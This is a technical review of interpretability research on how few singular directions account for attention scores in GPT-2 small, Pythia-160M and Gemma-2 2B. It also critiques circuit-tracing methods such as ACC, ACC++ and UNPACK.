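Only measurements on actual text can show how many of a head's 64 direction pairs account for a given score. Franco and Crovella measured this in GPT-2 small in 2024 and found that the number is usually low. Later studies using other methods and models have supported this finding. But some of the evidence is much stronger than the rest, because the simplest way of counting gives low numbers even for random data.

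### The hypothesis and the counting rule

Franco and Crovella's sparse decomposition hypothesis applies to heads that detect one thing in a low-dimensional part of the destination vector and another in a low-dimensional part of the source vector. It predicts that when both tokens have large components in those parts, a distinct subset of the score's 64 terms will be large. It doesn't cover tokens that lack what the head detects, or heads whose task involves most of the space they read. This makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since a researcher can always attribute a dense score to a head with a broad task, but measurements can still show how often scores are sparse.

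Counting the large terms requires a rule for which ones are large. In GPT-2 small, a score typically has a few large positive terms and many others of either sign. Franco and Crovella therefore find the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less, treat that set as noise, and count the remaining terms.

For example, suppose a head had only six direction pairs, contributing 12, 7, 3, 2, −1 and −4, for a score of 19. Adding from the bottom, −4, −1, 2 and 3 sum to zero, and including the 7 would make the sum positive. The rule therefore discards those four terms and keeps 12 and 7, a count of two. The terms it keeps are always the largest positive ones, and the count is the smallest number of direction pairs whose contributions add up to at least the score. For a negative score, the rule as stated discards every term, so the count is informative only when the score is above zero.

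Franco and Crovella apply the rule separately to every head and every pair of tokens.

### Counts in GPT-2 small

The 2024 study used 256 IOI prompts of 14 to 20 tokens, with 106 different names, built from the 15 templates Wang and colleagues had used. Franco and Crovella counted directions only where a head was firing, meaning it put over 50% of its attention weight on one source token, and they left out attention to the first token.

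The count was usually 20 or fewer out of 64, and often only 2 or 3. It varied with the head's function:

- Head 4.11, a previous-token head, mostly used a single direction. Its task is to detect that two tokens are adjacent, which one feature could be enough to signal.
- Head 8.6, an S-inhibition head, used the same six or so directions again and again. In one typical case they produced a score of 28.1 and an attention weight of about 0.83.
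- Head 9.9, a name mover, used a larger set, though some directions recurred often. Twelve of them appeared in at least 100 firings.
- Head 3.0, a duplicate-token head, used a broad range of directions, as its task of matching identical tokens would suggest.

The counting rule doesn't refer to what a head does, so the match between counts and functions is some evidence that the counts reflect a real difference between heads. The evidence would be stronger if the match had been predicted in advance. Franco and Crovella made a more direct check on head 9.9. They took the key-side directions of its twelve recurring pairs and measured how far each token in the prompts extended into the space those directions span. This measure cleanly separated names from all other tokens, as expected for a head that attends to names.

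The IOI prompts are all built from similar templates, which might alone make their scores unusually simple. Franco and Crovella therefore repeated the count on the first 21 tokens of 256 texts from The Pile, a large collection of general text used to train language models, and the counts were again small. The templates are thus unlikely to explain the result, although 21 tokens is a short passage and the analysis again covered only heads that were firing.

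The 2024 study also looked at the same four heads when they were not firing. Each head again used a small and consistent set of directions, but an entirely different set from the one it used when firing. So the absence of the usual large terms does not fully explain why a head ignores a token. A later paper by Franco and Crovella, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, may explain part of this. It traces attention to the first token to "control signals", which are in the source token in GPT-2 small and in the destination token in Gemma-2 2B. These signals may overlap with the directions that heads use when not firing, but the 2024 study left out attention to the first token, so the two results are hard to compare.

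### Negative contributions

Some directions make large negative contributions, and the counting rule puts all of them in the noise set. Suppose the contributions to a score are 10, 6, 5 and −11. The total is 10, and the rule counts only the first direction because the other three contributions cancel. But the −11 is the largest contribution in magnitude. Without it, the score would be 21. GPT-2 small divides scores by 8 before softmax, so removing the −11 would make the token's attention weight relative to each competitor about four times as high.

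Franco and Crovella describe a head's score as a balance between a few strongly positive terms and a few strongly negative ones, and they observe that the negative terms help determine when a head does not fire. Their tracing method follows only the positive terms, which they list as a limitation. The directions that the rule selects can therefore account for the size of a high score, but they leave out the negative terms that lowered it. They also cannot show why a competing token scored low, which matters just as much for the attention weights.

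### Why a low count is weak evidence

A low count is weak evidence that any direction has a special role, as an invented example shows. Suppose a head's 64 contributions were independent random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that no direction had a special role. Their total would have a standard deviation of 8. When the total is 8, the four or five largest draws are usually enough to reach it. A total of 16 takes about nine draws. Even a total of 24, which random draws would exceed only about once in 700 tries, takes about 15.

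The counts are low because positive and negative draws cancel. On average, the positive draws add up to about 25 and the negative ones to about −25. The rule offsets the negative draws against the small and medium positive ones, which leaves only the largest few. It can distinguish a sparse score from one made of 64 small positive contributions, because the latter would need all 64, but it cannot reliably distinguish a sparse score from one in which many positive and negative contributions mostly cancel.

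A count of 20 or fewer is therefore weak evidence of sparsity. Counts of two or three are harder to get from random draws, unless the total is small compared with the individual terms. Judging this would require the size of each score relative to the spread of its terms, which the counts don't include. Franco and Crovella had a different concern, that their rule might be too permissive and include directions that do not matter. They suggested that a better rule could use each head's tendency to reuse certain directions. Both concerns can be right, since a rule can select few directions and still get some of them wrong.

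The 2024 count is also flawed because it explains the raw score, while attention depends on differences between scores. For the token that scored 20 − 2 = 18 in the first section's worked example, the counting rule keeps direction 1, which raised both tokens' scores equally, and discards direction 2, which made their scores differ.

*Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) replaces the raw score with relative attention, which is a token's score minus the average score of the other source tokens. A direction that adds the same amount to every token's score then contributes zero. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) applies the 2024 counting rule to relative attention. The result, called the reconstruction count, is the smallest number of directions whose contributions sum to at least a token's relative attention.

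On 128 IOI prompts with varied names, objects and templates, the reconstruction count in GPT-2 small was low for most of the heads examined and differed between heads with different functions. This removes the problem of directions that raise every score equally, but cancellation is still a problem because the rule is the same.

### A measure of sparseness

The 2026 study also used a second measure, which neuroscientists had developed to describe how neurons in the visual cortex of primates respond to images. For a list $v$ of $n$ contributions, it is

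$$S(v)=\frac{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i |v_i|\right)^2}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i v_i^2}.$$

If $m$ of the $n$ contributions have equal size and the rest are zero, $S(v)$ is $m/n$. It is therefore 1 when all contributions have the same size and $1/n$, or about 0.016 for 64 directions, when only one is nonzero. Lower values mean a sparser score, and multiplying $S(v)$ by 64 gives a rough effective number of directions. The measure ignores signs, so large negative contributions count as much as equally large positive ones.

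The two measures can disagree widely, as some invented cases show:

| The 64 contributions | Reconstruction count | $S(v)$ |
|---|---|---|
| One positive, the rest zero | 1 | 0.016 |
| Three equal and positive, the rest zero | 3 | 0.047 |
| Four of +10 and three of −10, the rest zero | 1 | 0.11 |
| Random normal draws that total one standard deviation | 4 or 5 | about 0.64 |
| All equal and positive | 64 | 1 |

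The random draws in the fourth row look almost as sparse as the second row by the reconstruction count, but far less sparse by $S(v)$. So $S(v)$ is the better test of whether a few directions dominate.

Even so, a head could have an $S(v)$ well below 0.64 without any special relation between its singular directions and the text. Each contribution is the product of one number from the destination token and one from the source token. If both numbers are random and normally distributed, their products vary more in size than the numbers themselves, and $S(v)$ falls to $(2/\pi)^2$, or about 0.41. Unequal singular values lower it further. The baseline for a real head therefore has to come from the same head and the same tokens, with only the directions changed.

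### Pythia over the course of training

*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* examines when sparse scores appear during training. It uses 130 checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from the open model Pythia-160M, spaced 1,000 training steps apart.

The study used a single IOI prompt in which Simon decides to give a basketball to someone and the right answer is "Andrew". It examined twelve heads from an IOI circuit that earlier work had identified in Pythia: four name movers, three induction heads, three S-inhibition heads, one previous-token head and one that the earlier work classed as copy suppression. For each head, the study decomposed relative attention on the pair of tokens that the head connects in the circuit.

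Early in training, the contributions were spread over many directions. By the end, most of the relative attention usually came from a few. The average $S(v)$ and the reconstruction count both fell during training, and the count ended at one to four directions for a typical head. Some of the twelve heads never became strongly sparse. The study suggests that more features may influence those heads, which is possible, but the same explanation would fit almost any exception.

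The architecture and the prompt stay the same throughout, so these curves show that the model acquires sparse scores during training, but they do not isolate the cause. At an early checkpoint, the heads have presumably not yet learned to attend to these tokens, so the hypothesis makes no prediction about those heads. Training also changes the singular values and the residual vectors, and either change could lower $S(v)$.

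### The rotation control

To separate these possibilities, the 2026 study repeated the calculation after randomly rotating each head's two sets of singular vectors, $u_k$ and $v_k$. It kept the singular values $\sigma_k$, and therefore the matrix's rank, and used the same residual vectors. The rotated terms no longer add up to the head's actual relative attention, so the control compares how evenly the terms are spread, not how large their total is.

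With rotated directions, $S(v)$ did not fall during training, and the contributions stayed spread out even at the final checkpoint, where the real directions gave a sparse result. A few large singular values alone therefore do not explain the sparsity, because the rotated version has the same singular values. The extra unevenness that comes from multiplying two random numbers does not explain it either, because the rotated version would have that too.

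The gap between the real and the rotated directions is the most important evidence in this section. Cancellation could produce a low count, and the singular values could produce a low $S(v)$, but neither can produce this gap. It means that training has aligned some of a head's singular directions with what distinguishes these particular tokens.

The control does not show that those directions are meaningful. A few directions are heavily over-represented in the residual vectors of language models, and according to the study, some singular vectors may simply line up with these. A random rotation would destroy that alignment as well as alignment with a feature such as "this token is a name", so the control cannot distinguish the two. Head 9.9's directions separate names from other words, which suggests that at least some of the directions are meaningful.

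### Why low rank is not the explanation

In Pythia, the largest contributions to relative attention often came from directions with some of the smallest singular values. Like the rotation control, this is evidence against the idea that scores are sparse because the QK matrix has only a few strong directions. If that were the reason, the largest contributions would come from the directions with the largest singular values.

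Lee (2026), in *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention*, compared the weights with the scores in every attention head of five language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. For the weights, Lee performed an SVD on each QK matrix and counted the components needed to cover 90% of the sum of squared singular values. For the scores, Lee ran the models on 256-token passages from five books, including works by Dickens and Darwin. For each head, Lee put all the scores from a passage in one table, subtracted each row's average, and counted the table's components in the same way.

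| Model | Directions per head | Components for 90%, QK matrix | Components for 90%, scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 64 | 49 | 2 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 64 | 38 | 8 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 128 | 75 | 11 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 128 | 70 | 11 |
| Mistral-7B | 128 | 66 | 10 |

These figures are medians over heads. In every model, the weights spread their strength over more than half of the available directions, but far fewer directions account for the scores on a given text. Lee concludes that the number is small because of the text and how the model represents it.

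That supports the case against low rank, but it does not measure sparse decomposition. A component of Lee's table is a pattern across tokens, not a direction in the residual stream, and one such pattern can involve every singular direction of the head. Suppose the tokens in a passage differed along only one direction, and that direction lay at an oblique angle to all of the head's singular directions. One component would then be enough to describe the table, but each score would still split into 64 terms of comparable size. A large score for the first token in nearly every row would also produce one dominant component, whatever the rest of the table looked like, which may partly explain the very low figure for GPT-2. Lee's averages also cover all 256 positions, including later tokens that the model masks out.

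Covering 90% of the variation in the scores is also not enough to reproduce where a head attends. When Lee kept the top ten components, the median difference between the original and approximate attention weights, summed over all source tokens, was 0.31 to 0.46. This sum counts each shift twice, once where weight is lost and once where it is gained, so about 15–23% of a head's attention moved to different tokens. With 40 components, 3–7% moved. Softmax can turn a small error in the scores into a noticeable change in the weights.

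### Few directions per score, many per head

Even when a few directions account for each score, the head may still need the others. Different tokens can use different directions, so over enough text a head may use most of its directions.

*Scaling Attention via Feature Sparsity* (2026) collected queries and keys from Qwen3-0.6B, whose heads have 128 dimensions, on a sample of The Pile. Covering 90% of their variation typically took 50 to 60 dimensions, which is less than half of the total but far more than the one to four directions that account for a typical score in Pythia's IOI heads.

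Sanyal and colleagues permanently removed directions from attention heads and found that they could remove many in the layers their ranking predicted to be most redundant. RoBERTa-base lost only 0.16 points out of 100 on a question-answering benchmark when the average head in those layers was left with less than half of its directions. In Llama-2-7B, removing directions from layers 8 to 11 raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, only from 5.47 to 5.58, but removing them from layers 4 to 7 raised it to 8.11. Keeping a fixed, short list of directions therefore works in some layers but harms the model considerably in others, even when data informs the choice of directions.

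If all of a head's scores depended on the same two or three directions, researchers could delete the others from the model with little harm. Head 4.11 may be close to that, at least on IOI prompts, but head 3.0 is not.

### How far the evidence reaches

The direct counts come mainly from two small models, GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, and mostly from the IOI task. In 2026, Franco and colleagues applied a related count to more tasks and a larger model. For each upstream component that influences where a head attends, they counted the singular directions through which it does so. Besides IOI, they tested Greater-Than, where a model completes a span of years with a plausible later year, and Gender Pronoun, where it chooses the pronoun that fits a name. They tested GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M on all three tasks, and Gemma-2 2B on IOI and Gender Pronoun. In all eight combinations of model and task,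 the most common number of directions was one.

This shows that low counts are not limited to IOI or the two smallest models, but each count covers only one component. If five components each wrote in a different direction, the count would be one for each, even though the score depended on five directions. The tracing method also considers each direction of each component separately and stops once it has removed enough of them to bring the attention weight below a threshold, so it can miss other directions that contribute to the same score.

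Pythia's training curves and their rotation control use only twelve heads and one prompt. Any uncertainty range around the curves reflects differences between the heads, not how much the result would change with other text. All twelve heads were already known to have a clear function in the task, so they are more likely than most heads to respond to something specific. Running the rotation control on many heads and on ordinary text would take fairly little compute and would show whether these twelve are typical.

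The 2024 counts cover more heads, but they include a head only when it is firing. This selects for sharp attention to a single token and excludes heads that spread their weight over many tokens. Franco and Crovella see no obstacle in principle to decomposing those heads' scores, though they expect the likely causes and functions to be harder to identify.

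## Choosing the components responsible for one attention decision

A short list of directions doesn't show which parts of the model wrote along them. Most earlier heads write something into the space that a given later head reads. Some of these contributions determine where the later head attends, but most make no practical difference. Between 2024 and 2026, the Boston University group developed three versions of a method for finding the contributions that matter. Each needs only one run of the model on one text. The versions differ in how they measure a contribution and when they stop looking for more.

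### Singular vector tracing

The 2024 version, singular vector tracing, begins with the directions that the counting rule from the previous section keeps for one head and one pair of tokens. Franco and Crovella take the vector $o$ that an earlier head wrote at the destination token and measure how far it extends along those directions:

$$c=\sum_{k\in S}\sqrt{\sigma_k}\;(u_k\cdot o).$$

Here $S$ is the set of kept directions, and the square root divides each singular value equally between the two tokens. The same formula with $v_k$ measures what an earlier head contributed through the source token. Most of these contributions are small, so Franco and Crovella keep the smallest set of heads that accounts for at least 70% of the total.

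The procedure then repeats for each head in that set that fires on a source token other than the first, identifying the earlier heads that led it to attend there. The trace ends when no remaining head qualifies. The result is a graph that connects heads through the tokens they write to.

The formula only estimates a head's effect. The exact contribution would also multiply each term by the source token's component along $v_k$. Without that factor, the estimate for a head that writes along a direction is the same whether the source token's component along the partner direction $v_k$ is large or small. Selecting the directions first limits this error, because each kept direction already contributes a lot to the score.

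That selection is essential. When Franco and Crovella used all 64 directions to compute contributions to the name movers 9.9 and 10.0 at the final "to", many middle-layer heads scored highly and the S-inhibition heads did not stand out. With only the selected directions, most of the middle-layer heads dropped out and 8.6 became prominent, as did 7.3 and 7.9 for 9.9. A complete trace without the selection lacked most of the heads in the known IOI circuit and missed nearly everything written to source tokens.

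Franco and Crovella ran the full trace from the three name movers on 256 IOI prompts. Keeping only the connections that appeared more than 170 times left 21 heads. A trace from the name movers could include 16 of the 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit, and 11 of those 16 were among the 21. That gives a precision of 0.52 (11 of 21) and a recall of 0.69 (11 of 16).

These figures are hard to interpret. The 16 heads include the three where every trace began, so part of the overlap is guaranteed. But a head outside the published circuit may not be a mistake, and the precision of 0.52 doesn't distinguish errors from discoveries. Head 2.8, for example, attends to the verb ("gave") and feeds both 4.11 and 8.6, and earlier work had not discussed it. The trace also showed that important features of the indirect object's own token, which the name movers' keys depend on, appear very early in the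 model.

The bigger weakness is that the cut-offs (50% of the attention, 70% of the contributions, 170 of 256 prompts) do not directly measure whether the head would have attended elsewhere without these contributions, which is what a researcher wants to know. The trace also left out MLPs.

### Relative attention and ACC

In 2025, Franco and Crovella used that counterfactual to define the problem, which they call attention-causal communication (ACC). Given a head that attends from one token to another, the task is to find the fewest upstream components and the smallest subspace such that the head would not have attended there if those components had not written into that subspace. A signal is the part of a component's output that lies in this subspace.

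Two things make this difficult. There are infinitely many subspaces to search, and softmax is non-linear, so the attention weight doesn't split into a sum. ACC deals with the first by considering only subspaces that a head's singular directions span. For the second, it replaces the attention weight with relative attention, the measure from the previous section. In symbols, for source token $j$ among $m$ source tokens with scores $s_1,\dots,s_m$, it is

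$$\rho_j = s_j-\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{i\neq j}s_i .$$

Relative attention is linear in the scores, so it can be split exactly by direction and by component, just as the score can. It can also serve as a proxy for the attention weight, because any token that receives more than an equal share of the attention, $1/m$, has positive relative attention.

The proof uses the scaled scores $z_i=s_i/\sqrt{r}$. If token $j$ has a weight above $1/m$, then $e^{z_j}$ is larger than the average of all the $e^{z_i}$. The exponential function curves upward, so by Jensen's inequality this average is at least $e^{\bar z}$, where $\bar z$ is the average of the $z_i$. Therefore $e^{z_j}>e^{\bar z}$, and $z_j>\bar z$. A number above the average of a whole list is also above the average of the other numbers in it, so $\rho_j>0$.

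So if removing some contributions brings a token's relative attention down to zero, its weight can be no more than $1/m$. ACC uses this to choose what to remove. It first takes the smallest set of singular directions whose contributions add up to at least the relative attention. Within those directions, it takes the smallest set of components whose contributions also reach that total. Removing these components makes the relative attention zero or negative, so the head gives the token no more weight than it would if attention were spread evenly. This is what Franco and Crovella mean when they say the signals have a provable causal relationship to attention.

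The converse is false. Suppose three tokens have scaled scores of 1, 3 and −5. The first token's relative attention is $1-(-1)=2$, which is positive, but its weight is only 12%, well below a third. The −5 lowers the average of the other scores, even though its token gets almost no weight from softmax.

ACC can therefore remove more than it needs to. If the first token's score were 5 instead of 1, its weight would be 88% and its relative attention 6. Lowering its score by 2.7 would bring the weight down to a third, but ACC would search for contributions totaling the full 6 points. It would select some of those components only because of a token that gets almost no attention.

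The subspaces ACC found had few dimensions on the tasks Franco and Crovella tried. Its circuits matched the first published circuit for each task about as well as circuits from established methods did.

Unlike singular vector tracing, ACC also covers attention to the first token, often called an attention sink. Franco and Crovella found the control signals mentioned in the previous section by tracing this attention. They report "a surprising degree of global coordination across attention heads", which would make sense if many heads respond to the same control signals when no other token is more relevant.

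A separate analysis supports the GPT-2 result. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel) traces the sink to the learned query bias, the first MLP's transformation of the position vector, and structure in the key weights. The query bias is identical at every destination, so whatever singles out the first token has to be on the source side, where ACC found the control signals. Ran-Milo and colleagues also found that each of the three ingredients is dispensable, since models built without it still develop sinks, so it is not too surprising that Gemma-2 2B produces one differently, through the destination token.

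### ACC++

ACC chooses directions and components separately. If one component matters because of what it writes along direction 1, and another because of what it writes along direction 2, ACC would report both components writing along both directions. In ACC++, the 2026 version, Franco and colleagues make each candidate a single component writing along a single direction, so the method can exclude the irrelevant pairings.

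On the source side, a candidate covers what a component writes along one direction at every source token, including those that aren't attended to. A component that writes the same amount along that direction at every token raises all the scores equally, so removing it everywhere correctly shows no effect on the attention pattern. Removing it only at the attended token would make it look important.

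ACC++ also replaces relative attention with the attention weight itself. To rank the candidates, it has to divide that weight among them. Softmax is not a sum, so Franco and colleagues use integrated gradients, a general technique for dividing a function's output among its inputs. The technique moves all the inputs together from a baseline to their actual values, measures how much each input changes the output at each step, and adds up these changes for each input.

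The baseline here is a head whose scores are all zero and which therefore spreads its attention evenly. Let $C_{ij}$ be the amount that candidate $i$ adds to the score of source token $j$, and let $p_j(t)$ be the weight token $j$ would have if every score were $t$ times its actual value. For the attended token $s$, the credit for candidate $i$ is

$$\text{IG}_i=\frac{1}{\sqrt r}\int_0^1 p_s(t)\Big(C_{is}-\sum_j p_j(t)\,C_{ij}\Big)\,dt .$$

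The bracket is the candidate's contribution to the attended token's score minus its average contribution across all tokens, weighted by their attention at that step. The credits of all candidates sum to the actual weight minus $1/m$. Franco and colleagues approximate the integral with 64 steps.

At the start of the path, every $p_j$ is $1/m$, so the bracket in the formula equals the candidate's relative attention times $(m-1)/m$. ACC therefore measures how much each contribution would affect a head that spread its attention evenly, while ACC++ tracks that effect from there to the head's actual attention weights.

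The difference shows up when a rival token is strong. Suppose the scaled scores are again 5, 3 and −5, and one candidate adds 2 points to each of the first two tokens and nothing to the third. Removing it would leave the first token's weight at 88%, but relative attention still assigns it 1 of the 6 points, or 17%. Integrated gradients assigns it about 7.5%, which is better but not zero, because the path starts with attention spread evenly, where the third token still affects the first token's weight.

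For the two tokens in the first section's worked example, integrated gradients gives exactly the right answer. The rival token scored 21 and received 89% of the attention. Integrated gradients attributes the whole difference between 89% and 50% to the second writer along direction 2, and none of it to the first writer, even though the first writer supplied 16 of the 21 points.

After ranking the candidates, ACC++ removes them one at a time, starting with the most credited, and recomputes the attention weight with the real softmax after each removal. It stops when the weight falls below a threshold $\tau$. The removed candidates become the head's incoming edges in the circuit. To build a whole circuit, Franco and colleagues start from the components that directly raise the model's prediction of the answer and work backward, applying ACC++ to each head they reach.

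### Smaller circuits

ACC++ produces much smaller graphs than ACC. The table gives the average number of edges per prompt.

| Task | Model | ACC edges | ACC++ edges | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Gemma-2 2B | 7,086 | 215 | 97% |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 639 | 154 | 76% |
| IOI | Pythia-160M | 354 | 147 | 58% |
| Gender Pronoun | Gemma-2 2B | 806 | 7 | 99% |
| Gender Pronoun | GPT-2 small | 263 | 28 | 89% |
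| Gender Pronoun | Pythia-160M | 132 | 52 | 61% |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | 594 | 81 | 86% |
| Greater-Than | Pythia-160M | 177 | 88 | 50% |

The number of nodes also falls, from 205 to 85 for IOI in GPT-2 small and from 688 to 87 in Gemma-2 2B. A node is a component at a particular token position, so GPT-2 small can have 205 nodes even though it has only 144 heads and 12 MLPs.

With 215 edges instead of 7,000, a graph is perhaps small enough for a person to read. Franco and colleagues conclude that many of the components in the ACC graphs were spurious, since removing only the components on the shorter list is enough to stop the attention. The smaller circuits also overlap with published ones about as well as the ACC circuits did, so the reduction doesn't seem to have made them much less accurate by that measure.

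However, the two methods also stop at different points. ACC continues until the token's weight is guaranteed to be at most $1/m$, whereas ACC++ stops once the weight is below 1.5 to 2.5 times that level. Some of the reduction must come from this easier target. The published comparison doesn't show how much, but running ACC++ with a threshold close to $1/m$ would.

### The threshold and the search

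The threshold is $\tau=k/m$, where $m$ is the number of available source tokens, and a lower $k$ gives a larger graph. Franco and colleagues chose one $k$ per task by collecting all of a model's attention weights on that task, multiplying each weight by its $m$, and looking at the distribution. The curves bend sharply somewhere between 1.5 and 2.5, and each $k$ comes from that range.

At the end of a 16-token IOI prompt, $k=2.5$ gives a threshold of about 0.16. A head whose weight on "Mary" drops from 80% to 15% therefore counts as no longer attending to "Mary", although 15% is still more than twice an equal share. This threshold seems reasonable, but so do several others, and the choice of $k$ can determine whether an edge near the threshold appears. Franco and colleagues call their rule a heuristic and leave a principled one to future work.

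Any $k$ above 1 guarantees that the search ends. Removing every candidate sets all the scores to zero, so the head spreads its attention evenly at $1/m$, which is below the threshold.

The search doesn't guarantee the smallest possible set. ACC++ computes the credits once, with all the candidates present, and keeps the ranking fixed. But each removal changes the balance between tokens, so the candidate ranked tenth may matter more, or hardly at all, after the first nine are removed. Some shortcut is unavoidable because 7,616 candidates have too many subsets to check. One improvement that takes little compute would be to put each removed candidate back by itself at the end and drop it from the list if the weight stays below the threshold.

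If an MLP writes a signal that affects a head's attention, ACC++ includes the MLP in the graph but doesn't trace which earlier components caused it to write that signal. The graphs also have no edges for the information that a head moves, because every edge into a head represents only an influence on where that head attends. For example, in the IOI circuit, the duplicate-token heads affect the S-inhibition heads partly through the content that the S-inhibition heads copy. ACC++ can include this connection only if the duplicate-token heads also influence where the S-inhibition heads attend.

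### Automatic descriptions of signals

Knowing that an edge runs along "singular direction 14" doesn't explain much, so Franco and colleagues used language models to describe the signals in words. They adapted a procedure that other researchers had developed for sparse autoencoder features.

An attention score depends on both the destination and source tokens, so the first step takes a signal $p$ in the destination token and finds the source direction that produces the highest score with it. This direction is $\Omega^\top p$, scaled to length 1. When $p$ lies along a single $u_k$, it is the partner direction $v_k$. The procedure then searches 10,000 texts from The Pile for the token pairs that extend furthest along the two directions.

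A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 receives the 40 highest-scoring examples with the two tokens marked and writes a short description. A judge model, Gemma 3 27B, then receives 20 of those examples mixed with 20 random ones and decides for each whether the description fits the marked tokens. A signal counts as interpretable if the judge accepts the description significantly more often for the high-scoring examples than for the random ones. Franco and colleagues use Fisher's exact test for this and limit the expected share of false positives to 5%.

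They applied the procedure to the signals from 100 IOI prompts.

| Model | Signals | Median accuracy of the judge | Interpretable signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 13,406 | 0.70 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 15,316 | 0.65 | 50% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 22,223 | 0.60 | 31% |

Half the examples are random, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. The earlier work on sparse autoencoder features reported a median of 0.76. The GPT-2 result is respectable, given that these singular directions were not trained to be interpretable, whereas autoencoders are trained to find separate features. The decline from GPT-2 small to Gemma-2 2B is less encouraging for using the method on larger models, though three models are too few to establish a trend with size.

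The test is also fairly lenient. Based on the median precision and recall in GPT-2 small, the judge typically accepts about 17 of the 20 high-scoring examples and about 8 of the 20 random ones. A signal with those counts would have a p-value of about 0.004, even though its description also fits 40% of the random examples. In Gemma-2 2B, the corresponding share is nearly 60%. Franco and colleagues say that the criterion is meant to separate signals from noise, not to measure how good a description is.

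Another problem is that the 20 high-scoring examples shown to the judge are among the 40 that the first model used to write the description. Fresh examples would be a harder test. The first model was also supposed to decline to describe a signal whenever it was less than 90% certain, but it declined for fewer than 1% of signals in each model studied. Many of its descriptions then failed the test, so its confidence is unreliable.

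The examples behind a description can be more informative than the description itself. One signal from head 8.6 to head 9.9 is described as "the second element in a parallel pair or sequence". Many of its examples come from code and formulas, where a "2" follows a "1" or a "Y" follows an "X". It isn't obvious from these examples that the direction should also concern names in a sentence about a garden, and a reader who saw only the description might not notice this doubt.

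### From Dallas to Austin

Franco and colleagues illustrated a complete trace with the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Gemma-2 2B correctly completes with "Austin". Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues had used the same example in 2025, with a separate network trained to imitate the original model. ACC++ needs no such network, and its graph identifies individual heads and MLPs in the original model.

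The trace begins with the embedding of "Dallas", which already contains signals that later heads use. One of these signals is described, on the source side, as references to Dallas, Texas, or things associated with it. Along another path, heads move information from "state" to "containing" and then match "containing" with "Dallas". Head 16.3 connects "capital" with "is" at the end of the prompt.

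The decisive step comes two layers later, when MLP 17 writes a signal at "is", described as geographic associations, that makes head 18.5 attend to "Dallas". Head 18.5 then moves information about "Austin" to the end of the prompt, where MLPs 18 and 21 and head 22.0 strengthen it.

This plausibly explains how attention moves through the prompt, but not how the model recalls the fact. None of these steps links Dallas to Texas, or Texas to its capital. Information about Austin must either have been present at "Dallas" by layer 18 or have come from the way head 18.5 transforms what it copies. Earlier MLPs are an obvious place to look, but ACC++ doesn't trace the inputs to MLPs, so the graph also doesn't show why MLP 17 wrote the signal that directed head 18.5 to "Dallas".

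The descriptions in this trace also have less support than you might expect from the percentages above. Franco and colleagues obtained them from a stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash, and did not run them through the judge. Several are very general, such as "predictable continuations", which could apply to almost anything a language model does. In a second trace, Gemma-2 2B correctly answers "football" when asked what sport Tom Brady played, after an example about Jordan and basketball. A key head attends from the last token to "Brady", and the description of the signal responsible is "completion of words or phrases". The trace is useful for identifying the head and the tokens, but the description adds little.

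### Comparison with patching

Before these methods, researchers mostly found circuits by patching, which means running the model on two prompts, copying one component's activation from one run into the other, and measuring how the answer changes. Testing many components or connections this way takes many runs. Somebody also has to write the second prompt, and the choice of prompt matters because patching can detect only what differs between the two.

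ACC++ avoids both requirements. Tracing one prompt took about 5–10 seconds for GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M on a 28-core machine without a graphics card, and about a minute for Gemma-2 2B on an Nvidia A100. This makes it practical to trace thousands of prompts separately and compare the circuits. Describing the signals is much slower, taking about five days for the roughly 51,000 in the table.

ACC++ tests a narrower counterfactual than patching does. It subtracts candidates from one head's scores and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. If a component in layer 3 had written something different, the components in layers 4 to 8 might also have behaved differently, and the effect on a head in layer 9 could be larger or smaller than the subtraction predicts. Patching includes these changes because the model recomputes the later layers. Patching also measures the effect on the model's answer,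 which ACC++ does not. A contribution can determine where a head attends even if that head has no effect on the output, so testing whether the signals affect the output requires separate interventions.

### UNPACK

*Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) introduced UNPACK, which also works from a single run but fills some of the gaps in ACC++ by tracing through both MLPs and the information that heads move. It first measures how much each component directly raises the prediction of a chosen word, then passes this credit backward through the model until all of it reaches the token embeddings.

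At a head, UNPACK first divides the credit among the source tokens according to the head's attention weights and, in some variants, how much each token's information contributed. It then splits each token's share into three equal parts, for the upstream components that contributed to the key, the query and the information moved. UNPACK handles an MLP similarly, treating it as a lookup table in which each neuron responds to a weighted sum of the residual stream and, when active, writes a fixed vector. It divides the credit among the neurons, then among the components that contributed to each neuron's sum.

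Chen and colleagues tested six variants on 100 IOI prompts in GPT-2 small. With the best variant, the indirect object ("Mary" in the standard example) received more credit than any other token on 97% of the prompts. With variants that followed only the keys, this happened on at most 21%, so the queries and the moved information matter. In Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the indirect object received the most credit on every prompt.

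These rates are less impressive than they look, because a method that simply credited whichever token the model copied would also pick "Mary". Chen and colleagues therefore looked at the credit for predicting the wrong name, "John". The first "John" received 22% of the positive credit and the second only 7%, although they are the same word. This fits the known circuit, in which the second "John" causes the model to suppress the name.

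They also checked three connections that Wang and colleagues had described. For each, they started from the later head and ranked the earlier heads that contributed through the expected route. The S-inhibition heads had a median rank of 1 among contributors to the name movers' queries. The duplicate-token heads had a median rank of 1 for the information that the S-inhibition heads move, and the previous-token heads had a median rank of 3 for the induction heads' keys. Heads of the expected class appeared in at least 95% of the traces for each connection. But the researchers knew in advance which route to examine. Without that knowledge, MLPs and early heads can dominate the rankings because so many paths run through them. Chen and colleagues regard this as an open problem.

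UNPACK involves some arbitrary choices. It splits credit equally between key, query and moved information without measuring how much each one mattered. It also sets a minimum for the denominator when dividing credit in proportion to contributions, because the shares would otherwise become enormous when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. In a test on ten prompts, the indirect object ranked above the second "John" only half the time without this minimum, but every time with almost any minimum above zero.

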